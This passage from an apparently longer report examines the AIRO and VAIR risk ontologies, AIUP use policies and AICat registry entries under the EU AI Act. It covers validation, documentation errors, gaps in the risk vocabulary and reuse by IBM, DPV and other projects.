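This permission would not cover a university using Proctify to watch its employees in online meetings. The duty comes from one of the risks AIEduX identified, over-reliance, which also weakened the safeguard in VioGén. Software could compare such offers from several providers, or check a planned use against the permitted one.

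AIUP also adds its own test for whether a value matches. ODRL has an "is a" relation, but its specification leaves unclear whether this includes subclasses. AIUP's version explicitly includes them. A policy that permits use in education would therefore cover a narrower domain, such as vocational training, if the vocabulary declares it a kind of education.

The sample is deliberately short and leaves out the uses that the provider prohibits and the deployer's duty to report risks, both of which AIUP was designed to express. It also permits use only on students, whereas the AIRO file includes other people in the room as AI subjects. On a strict reading, the permission doesn't cover a flatmate who appears on camera, even though Proctify is meant to detect such people. A real contract would have to address this mismatch.

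The policy also cannot show whether a university has trained its instructors, which requires evidence from the university. A written duty to train them would still make it easier for an authority to establish who was responsible after an incident.

As with AIRO, some names changed between versions. The system's purpose is called `DetectCheating` in the 2024 paper but `DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest` in the thesis, so software would need a statement that the two are equivalent.

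### An entry for the EU database

Under Article 49 of the Act, providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them on the market or into service. Public authorities that deploy such systems must register too. Most entries will be public, but those on biometrics, law enforcement and migration go into a restricted section. Operators of critical infrastructure register nationally. Proctify would therefore have a public entry, while VioGén's would be restricted.

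Annex VIII lists the information that belongs in an entry. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2025), in *AICat*, developed a format for it by extending DCAT, a W3C standard for catalogues that the EU already uses for its data portals. DCAT version 3 can describe more than data sets, and AICat adds AI systems and models to it. Five of the required items correspond to AICat fields as follows:

| Item in Annex VIII | AICat field | Value for Proctify |
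|---|---|---|
| Trade name | `dct:title` | Proctify |
| Provider | `airo:isProvidedBy` | AIEduX |
| Intended purpose | `odrl:hasPolicy` | Link to a use policy |
| Market status | `tech:hasMarketAvailabilityStatus` | Available |
| Countries where the system is available | `dpv:hasCountry` | Italy |

Only the provider field comes from AIRO. The other fields come from established vocabularies, including the Data Privacy Vocabulary and its technology extension, which makes the entry easier to combine with other catalogues. For instance, a public buyer could search several providers' catalogues for exam-monitoring systems available in Italy.

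The sample entry does not itself include the purpose. It links to a policy that has a name and a type but no content, and the name differs from that of the AIUP offer. The code printed in *AICat* also uses two undefined abbreviations, so RDF software would reject it until they are defined.

AICat covers only short, self-contained facts, so it leaves out the longer descriptions in Annex VIII, such as the system's logic, the instructions for use and the summary of an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. It also has no complete set of rules for which fields are compulsory. Golpayegani and colleagues give one example of such a rule, that every system must have at least one provider, but they were waiting for official guidance before writing the rest.

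### Whether the database exists and will use AICat

The database did not yet exist in late July 2026. Maximilian Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission appeared to have postponed it to the second half of 2027. It is less clear when companies must start to register. The 2026 amendment moved the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, but Henning noted that it did not move the separate article on registration. The duty to register could therefore have begun on 2 August 2026, before the database existed.

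The amendment also changed the registration rules for systems that match an entry in Annex III but qualify for the exception in Article 6(3). Earlier drafts would have exempted their providers from registration. Under the final political agreement, these providers must still register but provide less information, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, also reports that the duty to register remains. AICat's list of fields for these systems predates the change, so anyone who uses it should compare it with the amended Annex VIII.

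No official format has settled which vocabulary to use either. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 71* provides that public information should be "easily navigable and machine-readable", but it prescribes no file format or vocabulary and mentions neither AIRO nor AICat. The Commission has to consult experts when it sets the technical specifications, so it could consider AICat, but AICat has no special position. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote that they expected the database to use an approach similar to AICat, but they cited no commitment from the Commission and called it a hope in their conclusion.

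They also identify a strong alternative, MLDCAT-AP, another extension of DCAT, which has the support of a Commission programme for common data formats. It describes machine-learning models and, unlike AICat, includes their risks. When they compared the two, MLDCAT-AP could not describe whole AI systems as the Act requires, so they suggested combining it with AICat. MLDCAT-AP's developers have since added concepts from the Act, according to Interoperable Europe's *MLDCAT-AP*. If these include the fields for registering whole systems, the Commission would have less reason to adopt AICat as well.

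## Quality checks, coverage and reuse by others

Golpayegani checked AIRO and VAIR against the competency questions, scanned them with automated tools and compared them with other ontologies.

For the first check, Golpayegani matched each question to a class and a relation. For example, "In which domain is the AI system used?" matches the class Domain and the relation `isAppliedWithinDomain`. All five questions of the high-risk test had a match, as did four more for recognising prohibited practices, which ask about the data, locality, consequence and impact. The questions about registration also needed terms from other vocabularies, such as DCAT. VAIR had all the specific terms needed for the Annex III rules, but Golpayegani did not assess whether it was complete for other purposes.

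A match means only that AIRO has a place for the answer. The question about impact has a match because the class Impact exists, no matter how few impacts VAIR lists. Golpayegani wrote the questions and the ontology, so a need the team overlooked would be missing from both. A harder test would have several people describe the same system in AIRO and check how closely their files agree.

### What the scanners found

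Golpayegani used the ontology editor Protégé to check the syntax, and two reasoners (programs that work out what follows from a set of definitions) to look for contradictions. OOPS!, the OntOlogy Pitfall Scanner, then searched for common design mistakes. It produces a list of warnings instead of an overall score. Five kinds remained:

- Some terms from other vocabularies had no definition.
- Some classes that might be expected to exclude each other could share members.
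- Some relations, such as `hasRisk`, had no restriction on their subject or object.
- Relations had no declared inverse, such as "provides" for "is provided by".
- Some classes looked equivalent to the scanner but were not.

Golpayegani deliberately left out the restrictions and inverses to keep AIRO flexible and small, and dismissed the last warning as a false alarm. The OOPS! service was offline in September 2024, so Golpayegani could not scan the final versions.

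Another scanner, FOOPS!, tests whether an ontology is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR). Golpayegani reported full compliance for both AIRO and VAIR. This is good evidence that people can find and legally reuse the files, but a fully FAIR vocabulary can still lack the terms a provider needs.

Golpayegani also compared the two with six general AI taxonomies and ten related ontologies. Unlike AIRO and VAIR, none of the six taxonomies was aligned with the AI Act or with standards. But such alignment was one of the team's own design goals, so the criteria favoured its work. The comparison also recorded only whether each taxonomy or ontology had a feature, not how well it worked. It did show that AIRO and VAIR lack an explicit classification of harms.

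### Errors in the published pages

The online documentation contains other errors besides the misspelling and wrong address described earlier. The first four in this table were in Golpayegani and colleagues' VAIR documentation in November 2025, and the other three were in the AIRO guide, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, in April 2025.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| The addresses behind `vair:` and `airo:` begin with "wwww" | Names built from them match no term |
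| "API" and "deep learning" have addresses outside VAIR | `vair:DeepLearning` does not match the listed term |
| The purpose of deciding on contract termination appears twice | A count of the entries is one too high |
| "General AI" and "artificial general intelligence" are separate terms with the same definition | A search for one misses the other |
| The relation for locality leads to a hardware platform | Software that applied this definition would classify a university as hardware |
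| The entry for control over output gives the address for locality | Anyone who copies the address records the wrong kind of fact |
| Two relations lead to misspelt classes, "AICapabiliy" and "takeholder" | Those classes do not exist |

An archived version of the ontology does not have the hardware error, so it may exist only in the guide, where a scanner that reads the ontology file would not find it. People who write AIRO data should therefore copy names from the source files.

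The guide also lists two relations that link a system to its user, `isUsedBy` and `hasAIUser`. If one provider uses the first and another uses the second, a simple query for either relation will miss the other provider's entries.

### Which harms VAIR names

Twenty-five of VAIR's 44 risk sources concern data. Fifteen of those come from applying the same five faults (biased, erroneous, incomplete, irrelevant and unrepresentative) to training, validation and test data. The other 19 risk sources include attacks, poor performance and organisational failings such as incompetent staff. VAIR has only one term, a general one, for risks that arise from the model itself. It has no hierarchy for risks themselves, which are the second step in AIRO's chain.

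The four consequences are bias, degraded accuracy, decreased robustness and decreased security. The five impacts are overreliance, the general term "wellbeing impact", and three kinds of wellbeing impact: physical injury, psychological harm and distorted behaviour. The harms from the earlier examples show how far these terms go:

| Harm | Matching impact in VAIR | Matching area of impact |
|---|---|---|
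| A driver's unfair dismissal (Uber) | None | Right to non-discrimination |
| Assault on a victim (VioGén) | Physical injury | Physical health, safety |
| A lost chance of a job (CVSorter) | None | Right to non-discrimination |
| Damage to a student's mental health (Proctify) | Psychological harm | Psychological health |
| Loss of dignity (Proctify) | None | None |

A provider could use "wellbeing impact" for the three harms without a match, but users could then not search for dismissals separately from humiliations. Non-discrimination is the only specific right among the areas of impact. AIRO's definition of an area of impact gives the right to privacy as an example, but VAIR has no term for it. VAIR also has no term for environmental damage, although AIRO's definition of impact includes the environment.

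The gaps are wider for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a catalogue of risks from generative and other AI, includes copyright infringement, harmful code, job loss and the loss of cultural diversity, none of which is in VAIR's lists of risk sources, consequences and impacts. The atlas also includes prompt injection, in which someone manipulates a model's input to change its behaviour, and jailbreaking, which bypasses a model's safeguards. VAIR's "adversarial attack" might cover both, but only loosely, because its definition is about causing a model to make a mistake.

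Golpayegani left the Act's duties for general-purpose models out of the project because there was not yet enough guidance on them. AIRO has a class for such models, so a provider can record that a system contains one, but must then invent names for much of what could go wrong.

### Risk sources in the Act's own requirements

VAIR also has gaps within the part of the Act it was designed for. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), a team from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, split the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate ones, which four raters then classified. Only 27 were mainly about risk sources specific to AI, while the others required processes or documents. The team derived 40 risk sources from the raters' notes.

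Those 40 overlap considerably with VAIR's 44. Both lists include unrepresentative data, data poisoning, low accuracy and lack of transparency. But VAIR has no risk source for inaccurate data labels or for feedback loops that reinforce bias. It has a single term for insufficient human oversight, while Schnitzer and colleagues distinguish several failings, such as an unsuitable interface and no way to stop the system.

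The lists also classify automation bias differently. It is a risk source in the 2026 list, a risk in the VioGén example, and an impact in VAIR, which calls it overreliance. Each choice is defensible because the classification depends on where one starts the causal chain. But an authority that searched only for impacts would miss files that record automation bias as a risk.

The 2026 list is not a definitive standard either. All four raters were AI specialists with similar backgrounds, and they agreed least on which requirements concerned AI risks. The list is also a minimum, because Article 9 requires providers to identify all foreseeable risks but does not name any. Schnitzer and colleagues left a formal comparison with existing taxonomies for later.

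### Larger lists of risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository has collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Different frameworks often describe the same risk, so this count is not directly comparable with VAIR's. Adding the entries to VAIR would require merging the duplicates, then classifying each remaining entry as a risk source, risk, consequence or impact.

The taxonomy that Eticas, an AI auditing organisation, published in 2026 is a closer comparison. Like VAIR, it is machine-readable and gives each term a permanent address. Version 1.4.0 has ten main areas of risk, including environmental impact, and links its terms to 14 other frameworks. Eticas also promises to keep the addresses stable and has rules for numbering versions. The same practices would have avoided some of AIRO's problems with changing names.

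Only the upper two levels of the Eticas taxonomy are open, and only for terms that Eticas considers established. The most specific terms are proprietary. A company could use the open categories as values for AIRO's class Risk, for which VAIR has no terms, but it would still need its own names for more specific risks.

### Whether context explains the gaps

The team replies that risks depend on context and that others are meant to extend VAIR. Golpayegani adds that AIRO describes an impact by who suffers it and which area it affects, so not every harm needs its own name. For example, Uber's dismissals could be described as an impact on drivers in the area of non-discrimination.

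Ikhsan, Kiesling and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern-based AI Risk Assessment*, provide some support for this. Working at the Vienna University of Economics and Business and the software company Graphwise, they reused AIRO and VAIR to assess a Graphwise tool that builds taxonomies with a large language model. The risk is hallucination, meaning that the model produces false content. They worked through two possible uses:

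| Step | Orthopaedic treatment | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Consequence | A wrist bone appears under the bones of the forearm | Products appear in the wrong categories |
| Impact | A patient may get the wrong treatment | Customers are confused and the shop loses sales |

The same risk leads to very different impacts, so a fixed list attached to the tool would not have been enough. A developer could supply the first part of the chain, and each deployer could complete it. This also makes AIRO's separation of risk from impact useful beyond legal compliance.

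But VAIR's short list also omits hallucination, one of the best-known problems of language models, so Ikhsan and colleagues had to add a term for it. Context does not explain the omission, since the risk was the same in both uses. VAIR also needs terms for more than one specific right if impacts are to be described by area.

Their medical example also misapplies VAIR's `AssessingHealthRisk`, using it for the system's purpose although VAIR defines it as assessing a health risk *posed by* a person. The neighbouring terms concern security and irregular immigration, so the term evidently comes from the Act's entry on migration. A search for systems that screen migrants could therefore return one that helps doctors treat broken bones. Neither the competency questions nor the scanners would detect this kind of misunderstanding.

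### Citations and borrowed questions

By August 2024, Golpayegani had found 25 citations of the project's five main papers, excluding self-citations. Most of the ten works that cited the 2022 AIRO paper mentioned it only as related work or background. One, by researchers independent of ADAPT, reused AIRO itself in Doc-BiasO, an ontology for documenting bias.

The 2023 paper on the high-risk test had more practical influence. Of the eight works that cited it, five used its five questions. One of these was a template for AI impact assessment reports by a research group at Nokia Bell Labs, independent of ADAPT. The template uses the questions to describe how people will use a system and suggests VAIR as a guide for the answers. It is not machine-readable, so it borrows the structure of the questions. The same group produced three of the other four works, so the five are not five separate adoptions.

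### IBM's use of AIRO

IBM is the clearest case of a large company reusing AIRO's actual terms. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from IBM Research that combines nine risk taxonomies in one graph. A user describes a planned AI system, a language model suggests risks, and the user reviews them. The software then shows related risks from other taxonomies, with possible controls and tests.

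IBM's ontology bases its concept of risk on AIRO and DPV. In its technical documentation, *Class: Risk* uses the identifier `airo:Risk` for the class and also reuses `airo:hasDocumentation`. *Slot: hasRiskControl* reuses the identifier of AIRO's relation for controls. RDF data from the two projects could therefore be combined at those points.

IBM adopted only part of AIRO's model. Its risk class has no field for a consequence or an impact, so it does not reproduce AIRO's four-step chain. IBM's software gets its specific risks from lists such as the company's own atlas and the MIT repository.

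Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and an exploratory integration with one of IBM's flagship products. According to IBM's *Concepts*, many enterprise customers have used the Risk Atlas. Their use of it is evidence of demand for IBM's list of risks, but it does not show that any customer writes AIRO files.

### Reuse within ADAPT's network

The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) has adopted AIRO and VAIR most substantially. Version 2.0 extended DPV from personal data to AI, partly through Golpayegani's contributions, and included concepts from both. Full integration was still under way when Golpayegani finished the thesis. W3C's *AI Technology Concepts*, the specification of DPV's AI extension, now describes both as incorporated into the DPV vocabularies.

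DPV reuses the concepts but gives its versions their own addresses, so a query for an AIRO term will not find the DPV equivalent unless someone has recorded that they correspond. The adoption is also not independent, since *Risk Extension*, the specification of DPV's risk terms, lists both Golpayegani and Pandit among its authors. Most of the other authors work outside ADAPT, however, so the concepts have had some review by other people.

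The concepts may also reach other projects through DPV. The data file from Eticas declares abbreviations for DPV's AI and AI Act extensions, which suggests that Eticas considered it useful to connect to DPV, though it doesn't prove that the file makes much use of the terms.

The Health AI Risk Taxonomy (HART) extends AIRO with risks drawn from health incidents in AIAAIC. Golpayegani developed it with a legal researcher, two technology ethicists and another knowledge engineer in the PROTECT network. HART reuses AIRO directly, though not independently, and is an example of the sector-specific extensions that the team recommends. Golpayegani's comparison lists no proof of concept for HART, so its practical value remains uncertain.

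PROTECT researchers also used VAIR in A-ERAP, a tool that labels descriptions of AI systems automatically. At Trinity, one student extended AIRO to cover bias tests, and another used language models to label incidents with AIRO concepts. The second project could help incident registries, because writing a graph by hand for every incident in a large collection would take too long.

ADAPT's Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology (TAIR) instead links the Act's individual requirements to the terms they use. In *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards*, Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024) hope that doing the same with ISO standards will show how far a company that follows a standard also complies with the Act. They extracted 118 requirements and 46 defined concepts.

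TAIR cites AIRO but does not use AIRO's terms in the published model. Two of TAIR's three authors also worked on AIRO. Schnitzer and colleagues note that TAIR relies on an outdated version of the Act. They also cite AIRO and VAIR without reusing either, and suggest examining how their own list fits with AIRO.

### Companies, regulators and registries

IBM and Graphwise have found parts of the vocabularies useful in research and software. Neither case involves a provider using AIRO to document its own high-risk system for an authority.

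None of the projects described here is a regulator's working system or an incident registry's own database. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has an entry for AIRO, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, but this doesn't show that anyone uses it. AIAAIC would be a natural adopter, since its incidents supplied the first AIRO examples and the risks in HART. Golpayegani helped develop AIAAIC's taxonomy, but recorded in the 2024 comparison that the taxonomy had no machine-readable format.
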